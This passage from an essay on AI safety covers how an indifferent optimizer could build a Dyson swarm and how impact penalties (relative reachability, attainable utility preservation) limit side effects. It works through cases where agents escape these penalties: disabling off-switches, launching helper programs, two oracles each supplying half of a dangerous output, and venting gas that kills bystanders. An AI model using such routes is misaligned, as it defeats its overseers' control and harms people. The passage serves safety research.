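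Because each batch of collectors speeds up the work on later batches, growth is slow at first and then explosive. Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four of those years. Armstrong and Sandberg don't discuss the Earth's light, but their schedule implies that most of the dimming would come between about year 32 and year 36, because material that leaves Mercury in those last four years takes another five to become working collectors. A swarm that keeps doubling covers less than 1 percent of the sphere seven doublings before it is complete. People who waited to act until noon looked darker would have very little time left, although astronomers would have seen Mercury shrinking before then.

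The last stage of this schedule is probably too fast. The pseudonymous blogger thequantummilkman pointed out in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that the mining equipment would melt. If Mercury received the Sun's entire output and turned it all into heat, its surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate that heat away, and no known material stays solid above about 4,000 kelvin. Keeping the planet cool enough for the machinery would add between decades and millennia to the schedule, depending on the temperature the machinery could withstand.

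This objection applies mainly to dismantling all of Mercury, which a swarm may not require. Armstrong and Sandberg allowed for collectors as heavy as iron sheets 0.5 mm thick, but thought the most likely design was a film about 0.001 mm thick on a network of struts. The film for the whole sphere would weigh about a thousandth as much as Mercury. With light enough struts, the machines could finish the swarm while Mercury was still nearly whole, and the mining would use much less power.

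Collectors turn sunlight into work and heat, and the work mostly becomes heat later. A complete shell at Mercury's distance that radiated all this energy outward would settle at about 360°C and glow only in the infrared. The Earth might then receive about as much energy as before, but plants cannot live on infrared light, so crops would die at any temperature. If the collectors sent their heat away from the Earth, the planet would also freeze. According to Balbi and Lingam's energy balance, losing a tenth of its sunlight without any infrared in return would cool it by about 7.5 degrees, more than the difference between now and the last ice age.

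Building the collectors outside the Earth's orbit would not block its sunlight, but it would heat the planet. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, calculated that life on Earth could survive a sphere of solar cells only if the sphere extended beyond the Earth's orbit. Even there, a complete sphere would be fatal, because it would radiate heat back onto the planet. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* gives the warming as 140 degrees. As a compromise, Peters suggests a partial sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, which would turn 4 percent of the Sun's output into electricity and warm the Earth by less than 3 degrees.

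Four percent of the Sun's output is about 760 billion times the energy people use today, so an optimizer with a modest goal would never need more. One with an unlimited goal and no concern for people would have good reasons to build closer to the Sun. A square metre of collector at Mercury's distance receives 30 times as much light as one at Peters's distance. Solar cells would overheat that close to the Sun, but mirrors that feed heat engines, which Armstrong and Sandberg preferred, can work at higher temperatures. An indifferent optimizer would also have no reason to leave a gap for the Earth's light, even though doing so would give up only a tiny share of the total.

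Moving into space also would not protect people from what an optimizer does beforehand. Its first mines, factories and launch sites would be on Earth. If energy use there doubled every year, the heat would reach dangerous levels in about a decade, while the swarm would take more than thirty years to build from its first square kilometre of panels. An optimizer that moved its growth off the planet early would spare people most of the heat, and it might do so because waste heat is easier to shed in space. How much of the Earth it used first would depend on how difficult the move was.

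### What human expansion did to other species

People have already changed the planet at other species' expense, mostly without hostility. Biologists generally consider the conversion of land and sea to human use the main direct cause of recent biodiversity loss. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the total mass of plants has roughly halved since civilization began, a loss of about 450 gigatonnes of carbon. Crops contain only 10 gigatonnes. Farmers cleared most of the lost vegetation because they wanted the land under it, and the plants were often just in the way.

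Animals' bodies mattered more. The mass of wild land mammals has fallen about sevenfold since before the extinctions that began about 50,000 years ago, in which about half of the large species died out. Bar-On and colleagues say people contributed to those extinctions, and hunting was probably part of it. Whaling and other hunting at sea reduced the mass of marine mammals about fivefold. People did kill some of these animals for the atoms in their bodies, because they could eat the meat and burn the oil. This part of the record fits Yudkowsky's sentence best, but it doesn't carry over well to machines that run on electricity and can get carbon more easily from coal or the air.

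Animals useful to people have multiplied. Livestock now outweigh all wild mammals by about 14 to 1, and growth in livestock and human populations is the main reason the total mass of mammals has quadrupled. An optimizer that needed people might likewise keep a great many of them, but cattle and pigs have little control over how they live, despite being useful.

Human destruction of habitat is most useful as a comparison for how an AI could kill people. Someone who drains a marsh can kill its frogs without hating them or gaining anything from their bodies. The comparison is a weaker guide to how far the process would go. People need much the same air, water and temperatures as other mammals, so even the most careless human expansion has had to leave a planet on which mammals can live. Machines do not need those conditions. People also value wildlife enough to have created nature reserves and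 stopped most whaling, whereas an optimizer indifferent to people would do nothing comparable to protect them. The human record may therefore understate how much such an optimizer would change its surroundings.

In other ways people are better placed than the animals were. They could see a spreading industry coming, work out what it would do and attack the sites it depended on. They also survive bad conditions unusually well, and some might last a long time in shelters with stored food and their own power. An AI would also have access to the rest of the solar system, which human farmers never had. If it cared even slightly about people, it could get nearly everything it wanted from there.

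Farmers and loggers have also wiped out insect species that nobody had described. They could not have weighed those species against the value of the land, because they did not know the insects were there. This is probably the closest human parallel to a system with no concept of people. The elephant is a better parallel for people facing an AI that understands them, since everyone who clears an elephant's forest knows what an elephant is.

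## Penalties on side effects that protect people without representing them

A system with no concept of people cannot choose to spare them, but it could leave its surroundings mostly unchanged. Some researchers hope to protect people this way by adding an impact penalty to the objective, which lowers the system's score in proportion to how much it changes the world or its own options. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argued in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that this should help because the world already suits people fairly well, so a random change is more likely to be very bad for them than very good.

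Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, described an AI that maximizes

U = u − λD

where u is its score on the task, D is the size of its impact, and the weight λ sets how much impact matters. They wanted to avoid listing everything the AI must not do, because the list would have to grow with the AI's power. A powerful AI told to filter spam, for example, could succeed by shutting down the internet.

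An impact penalty needs a baseline to measure change against. Armstrong and Levinstein chose the world in which nobody ever turned the AI on. To make that a real possibility, they would send the start signal through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares its predictions for the two cases across millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hoped the AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of these facts.

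One of their formulas for D takes the largest change in the probability of any combination v of these facts:

D = max |P(v | on) − P(v | off)|

This measure is too insensitive as it stands. Suppose the list has twenty facts, each as unpredictable as a coin toss. Each of the million or so combinations then has a probability of about one in a million. If the AI fixes one fact for good, half of the combinations double in probability and the rest become impossible, so D is only about one in a million. Comparing the facts one at a time would give 0.5.

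### A box over a drain

Two later methods measure impact by what the agent itself can still do. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalize an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. Let ρ(s, x) be 1 if the agent can get from state s to state x, and 0 if it can't. If s is the current state, b is the baseline state and |S| is the number of states, then

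D = (1/|S|) Σ max(ρ(b, x) − ρ(s, x), 0)

where the sum runs over every state x. In this simple version, D is the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach.

In attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed in *Conservative Agency*, the designers give the agent N auxiliary goals that it never has to pursue. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to score on goal i if it took action a in state s, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The penalty averages the changes:

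D = (1/N) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues expected the ability to achieve one goal to be linked to the ability to achieve others. Spilled paint, for instance, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, probably including the goal the designers should have specified.

Both penalties can be worked out by hand for a small room, three cells deep and four wide. A box stands on a drain in the middle row, second from the left, and the agent is in the cell below it. The agent earns points for uncovering the drain, loses one point per move, and can push the box but not pull it. It can uncover the drain in one move by pushing the box up against the top wall, or in three by walking round to the left side and pushing the box right.

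A state consists of the positions of the box and the agent, so there are 12 × 11 = 132 states. If the agent pushes the box right, it can still reach all of them. If it pushes the box against the top wall, it can never get between the box and the wall, so the box can only slide along that wall. That leaves four positions for the box and 44 states. If the agent then pushes the box into the top left corner, 11 states remain.

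For attainable utility preservation, take five auxiliary goals, each worth 1 if the agent can still achieve it and 0 if not. Four of them are to have the box in the cell to the right of the drain, in the top left corner, in the top right corner, or in the bottom right corner. The fifth is for the agent to stand in the bottom left corner. The total penalties, before weighting, are:

| Final position of the box | States still reachable | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
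|---|---|---|---|
| Right of the drain | 132 | 0 | 0 |
| Against the top wall | 44 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| In the top left corner | 11 | 0.92 | 0.6 |

Pushing the box up saves two moves, and so two points. With relative reachability, the agent takes the longer route if λ is above 3, since 3 × 0.67 is about 2. With attainable utility preservation and these five goals, λ has to be above 5. Neither calculation includes a reason anyone would want the box away from the wall.

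A simpler penalty would be 1 whenever the agent can no longer restore the baseline exactly. It would be the same for the wall and the corner, so an agent that had already pushed the box against the wall would have no reason to keep it out of the corner. Krakovna and colleagues tested this penalty in a similar grid. It failed with every baseline, while both other methods came close to the best possible score.

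The two methods differ more when the agent prefers to reach goals sooner. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a goal's value by 0.9, and the agent stands to the left of the box, ready to push. The goal of having the box right of the drain is worth 0.9 if the agent pushes now and 0.81 if it waits a step. Attainable utility preservation counts this gain of 0.09 as impact. Relative reachability ignores gains and counts only the states that the push makes slower to reach.

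### Choosing the baseline

The starting state is a reasonable baseline in a room where only the agent moves anything, but it works badly where the world changes by itself. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated sushi restaurant in which a belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. With the starting state as the baseline, both methods led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because the change could not be reversed once the customer ate it.

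Another option is to compare the world with what it would be if the agent had never acted. The agent then leaves the sushi alone, but it may undo its own work. In another test, it earned points for taking a vase off a belt before the vase fell and broke. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counted as impact at every later step. The agent therefore put the vase back on the belt after collecting its points.

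Turner and colleagues avoid this with the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Saving the vase then incurs one penalty, and breaking it later does not cancel that penalty. To include slow effects, the agent can also predict what would happen if it did nothing for several more steps after either choice, and compare the results.

They tested versions of their method on five small grids. Depending on the grid, the agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling its own off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

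| Version | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Never-acted baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Stepwise, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The relative reachability agent in this comparison used the never-acted baseline and counted only losses. Disabling an off-switch preserves the agent's options, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it. Turner and colleagues also penalize gains, partly because designers need to be able to switch off an agent with the wrong goal.

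Doing nothing is not always a safe standard of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash, so spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes finding safe baselines for tasks that need constant control as an open problem. In running a dam, for example, if doing nothing during a storm would let the dam burst and destroy the town below, the baseline already includes the town's destruction, so the system can destroy the town in some other way with little penalty.

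### Green cells in SafeLife

These grids have a few dozen states each, while SafeLife, the game for studying side effects, has billions. It follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells come alive or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, so one careless move can disrupt a large pattern. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) thought both methods needed more research before they could work in worlds like this.

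Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used attainable utility preservation to try to limit side effects. Their agents earned points for creating grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. Green cells earned nothing, and they measured side effects by how much the final green patterns differed from what they would have been without the agent.

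The agent needed only one auxiliary goal, and nobody designed it to protect green cells. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while the program collected pictures of the game. A network then learned to compress each picture into a single number, and making that number high became the auxiliary goal. The results compare agents with the penalty to agents that learned by the same method without it:

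| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells | 27.8 percent | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75 percent | About the same |
| Create grey cells, more green cells | 63 percent | Lower |
| Create grey cells, with new yellow cells appearing at random | 39 percent | 11 percent higher |

An agent with a cruder penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting state, did less damage in two of the three tasks where little else changed. In the task with yellow cells, it wandered and usually earned no points.

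This is good evidence that an agent can spare things its objective ignores and nobody told it to protect. But the auxiliary goal came from pictures in which the green cells were visible, so the experiment doesn't show that the penalty would protect something the agent couldn't observe.

### Taking a coalfield and killing bystanders

Attainable utility preservation directly penalizes an agent for gathering resources, because resources change what it can achieve. It roughly penalizes changes in the agent's power, as the power-seeking theorems define power. However, the penalty is often much smaller than what the agent gains from the resources.

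Turner and colleagues' off-switch test shows why. Each step's reward counted for 0.996 times as much as the previous step's, so one point per step forever was worth 250 points. Suppose the agent's only auxiliary goal is to stay on. Disabling the switch now is worth 250, and waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249. The penalty is the difference, 1, even though the agent would have lost all 250 points by being switched off. A version of the agent that compared only single steps did disable the switch. Comparing against a longer imagined pause solved the problem, because the shutdown came during that pause.

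Attainable utility preservation discourages an agent more from taking a rare opportunity than from taking something that is always within reach. Suppose a coalfield would earn the power system an extra point per step on every auxiliary goal. The penalty for taking the coal today would be 250 if the system would otherwise lose it, but only 1 if it could equally well take it tomorrow. Imagining a week of inaction doesn't change the penalty of 1, because the coal would still be there. If the coal also earns a point per step on the system's real objective, taking it gains 250, so with a penalty of 1, λ has to be above 250 to prevent the seizure.

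Killing people may incur no penalty at all. Suppose the power system has a tank of toxic gas to dispose of. It can vent the gas on a still night, which will kill everyone in a nearby village, or send it away by truck. It has three auxiliary goals, with these invented values for what it could achieve on each:

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Vent the gas | Send it by truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the reservoir full | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
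| Run every turbine | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Lay new cable | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Average change | – | 0 | 0.02 |

The villagers neither help nor hinder any of these goals, so their deaths leave all three values the same. Trucking the gas away, however, ties up vehicles the system would need for laying cable, so the penalty favours the option that kills the villagers.

The result would be different if the villagers affected the system's work. If they repaired its turbines, their deaths would lower the second value, provided the system's model included that connection. If they kept cutting its cables, their deaths would raise the third value, which attainable utility preservation would also penalize, though a penalty on losses alone would not. In this example, attainable utility preservation gives some protection to people who repair or sabotage the system's equipment, but none to bystanders.

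Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli acknowledge that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary values don't reflect. In the test with the pacing person, the agents avoided him even though nobody had specified that he mattered. His position was part of the state, and their random goals covered all the states, so removing him changed what they could achieve. An optimizer that represented people only as moving obstacles might spare them for the same reason. But the penalty can't register harm to people if the optimizer's model contains no trace of them.

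Relative reachability would count the villagers' deaths if its states recorded who was alive. But it measures each lasting loss by the number of states it rules out, which gives odd results when there are many things to lose. Suppose a valley has 100 farmhouses, and the system can destroy each one independently but rebuild none. Destroying the first puts half of all states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. The second adds 0.25 and the tenth only about 0.001. The other ninety together add about 0.001, so a system that has to destroy ten farmhouses has almost no reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps by learning the weights from people's feedback.

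The gap for bystanders follows from measuring only what the agent itself can do, as Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) observed in *Be Considerate*. They would instead reward the agent partly for how well others could do in the state it leaves behind. If V(s) is how much somebody could achieve from state s, the agent's final reward includes

α Σ P(V) V(s)

where α sets how much the agent cares about others and P(V) is the probability that somebody has the interests V describes. The agent needs no list of who exists. It does need a set of possible interests, and if none of them depends on clean air, venting the gas still costs nothing. Their method is therefore a compromise, in which the designers supply some information about people without the agent having to identify anyone. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) moves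 further from ignorance by combining the stepwise baseline with an agent that imagines itself in others' situations.

### A weight that permits nothing useful

One commenter on Kumar and Garrabrant's post worried that an impact measure strong enough to prevent every catastrophe would probably produce an AI that never did anything. Small-scale experiments have shown something similar. In the five grids, Turner and colleagues' agent never reached the goal when λ was above 1, because reaching it would have ended the agent's ability to pursue every auxiliary goal. In SafeLife, the agent became more cautious when they raised λ from 0.1 to 0.5, and at higher values it stopped moving.

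The natural way to set λ is to start high and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that a designer might take a million steps through values at which the AI does nothing, and that the next step might lead straight to dangerous behaviour. Suppose a harmless plan would gain 10 points with an impact of 5, and a disastrous plan would gain 100 points with an impact of 40. Their scores are

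10 − 5λ and 100 − 40λ

and doing nothing scores 0. As λ falls, the disastrous plan becomes better than doing nothing at 2.5. The harmless plan doesn't become better than doing nothing until λ is below 2, by which time the disastrous plan scores at least 20. No value of λ makes the agent choose the harmless plan, because the disastrous one gains more per unit of impact.

Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy is to give the AI a bounded goal, on which it can fairly easily get close to the maximum score. If the task can never be worth more than 10 points, the disastrous plan scores 10 − 40λ, and the agent chooses the harmless plan at any λ between 0 and 2. The impact penalty therefore works much better with a bounded goal than it does alone.

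The range of useful weights may still be empty, because in a chaotic world almost any action changes a great deal. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI making breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. He has apricots instead of biscuits and, as a result, votes for the winning candidate. They don't want this to count as high impact, since many other small things could have had the same effect. Lindner and colleagues point out that the difficulty grows with the agent's ability to foresee such consequences, and that making it worse at prediction would also make it worse at avoiding harm. They favour Armstrong and Levinstein's suggestion to compare the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over all outside disturbances, instead of two exact histories. They knew of no one who had built such a penalty.

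Armstrong and Levinstein also considered exempting the AI's output from the penalty. The power system could then print a design that transformed the region, while the penalty still discouraged it from affecting the world in any other way. But the exemption doesn't make the design itself safe.

### Undoing the work, or delegating it

The agent that put the vase back on the belt was undoing the purpose of its task. A power system with the same baseline might dismantle its plant after earning its reward. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive, but it also removes the incentive to undo harmful effects of the agent's own actions. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. When the stepwise penalty is calculated by assuming the agent does nothing further, the agent is penalized for the broken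 vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel the penalty.

Krakovna and other colleagues later proposed letting the agent undo things but rewarding it for every moment the task stays complete. Lindner and colleagues reply that an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing has a new reason to avoid being switched off. They prefer to use a causal diagram to separate the consequences of the goal from other side effects, and to let the agent undo the side effects but not the consequences. In the vase test, this would protect the vase, because saving it was the point of the task. In the shopping example, the agent could still close the door. This works for tasks with a clear end, but Lindner and colleagues had no general method for a task such as supplying power for thirty years.

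An agent could also escape the penalty by building a helper. Suppose the power system launches a second program that digs canals by itself. The canals then get longer even if the first system does nothing, so the stepwise baseline includes the digging and the penalty doesn't count it. Comparing the launch with imagined inaction would reveal the future digging, but attainable utility preservation measures it only through its effect on the first system's own options. A helper that digs far away and neither obeys nor obstructs the first system may leave those options almost unchanged.

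Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline avoids this, because a world in which nobody turned on the first AI would contain no helper. They also worried that many separate low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. One of their proposals uses this effect deliberately. Two AIs each calculate one coordinate for a laser that has to deflect an asteroid. Each assumes that the other is switched off, so it expects the laser to miss and its own answer to have no impact. The laser receives both coordinates and deflects the asteroid. Two oracles that each supplied half of a dangerous message could escape a penalty in the same way.

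*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) addresses agents that create other agents. It ranks five objectives in order of priority: obeying a human overseer, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, a form of attainable utility preservation, and the task itself. Nayebi proves an upper limit on the probability that such a system, including the agents it creates, violates any of the safety objectives. The further guarantee that people benefit on balance relies on both the attainable utility penalty and an overseer who turns the system off whenever letting it act would be worse than stopping it.

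### Choosing which changes count

Kumar and Garrabrant listed impact measures among the kinds of safety research that don't rely on human models, and called for more ways of measuring side effects independently of people. They noted that these measures make most sense for agents acting directly in the real world, and that such agents will probably need to model people anyway. A commenter on their post doubted that the measures were independent at all, because any practical measure has to group states together and ignore most differences between them, and designers choose the groups according to what people value.

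If the designers leave values out of a penalty, the AI can prefer the more harmful action. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a small amount of toxic waste and another produces a larger amount of harmless oxygen. For the same output, the AI prefers the toxic reaction because it releases less mass, and no choice of λ changes that preference to the oxygen. The penalty would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so for free. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a penalty needs some notion of which changes are bad, and that nobody yet knows how to specify one in general. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, also found low impact hard to define formally.

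The commenter's doubt is justified, but it matters less for protecting people from an ignorant system than it may appear. Designers can use what they know about people to choose the variables without putting a model of people into the system. Take the earlier example of the town whose river the power system diverts. If the designers add a penalty of λ million dollars for each cubic metre per second that the system diverts, it maximizes

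20√w − λw

where w is the amount it diverts. The penalty works exactly like the digging costs did. At λ = 3.16, the town keeps 90 of the river's 100 cubic metres a second. Designers could add similar charges for changes in temperature, sunlight and the composition of the air, so a penalty of this type could guard against much of the danger from lost habitat. It would not prevent the gas from killing the village unless somebody had also thought of the air there.

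### Penalties for language-model agents

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that existing impact measures suit only simple settings such as grid worlds, because they require the agent to observe the whole state. Nayebi's version relaxes this requirement by comparing averages over what the agent believes about the state. Most recent work on agents built from language models is more practical and relies on people to say which effects matter.

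In one experiment in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do one another favours that risked harming an absent team. When the researchers added a penalty for such harm, the harmful share of the favours they had set up as traps fell from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5 percent of favours instead of 77.5 percent. Automatic reports of errors caused by earlier actions seemed to help the agents find safer ways to do a favour.

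Other projects focus on whether an action can be undone, as relative reachability does. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) blocks an agent's use of a tool if there is no acceptable way to reverse the result. It checks this against a list written by people, and it improved the average results of four of the six airline-booking agents tested. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) classifies agents' actions by the same criterion. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that a common standard for connecting models to tools already lets a tool's provider mark it as destructive, although the marks are only advisory. Such lists are a sensible safeguard for bookings and payments, where people know what cancelling involves, but they don't protect against effects that nobody has listed.

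*HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether language-model agents, given no list or explicit penalty, will use extra fuel to avoid killing animals that their task never mentions. The choice resembles the one between the valley and the desert, except that language models have a concept of animals.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation more directly. They replaced the auxiliary goals with scores from several weaker models, each of which looks for a particular problem, such as harm or dishonesty. The penalty is the total difference between an action's scores and those of a cautious default action. Their method also sets the weight automatically. After each action,

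λ_new = λ + η(ℓ − α)

where ℓ is the harm that the action did, α is the average rate of harm that the operators will tolerate, and η sets the speed of adjustment. In text-based adventure games, this greatly reduced ethical violations, and with the most lenient target it did so without lowering the agent's score. Overman and Bayati add that controlling a long-run average is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The weight rises only after harm has occurred, which is too late if the harm is extinction.
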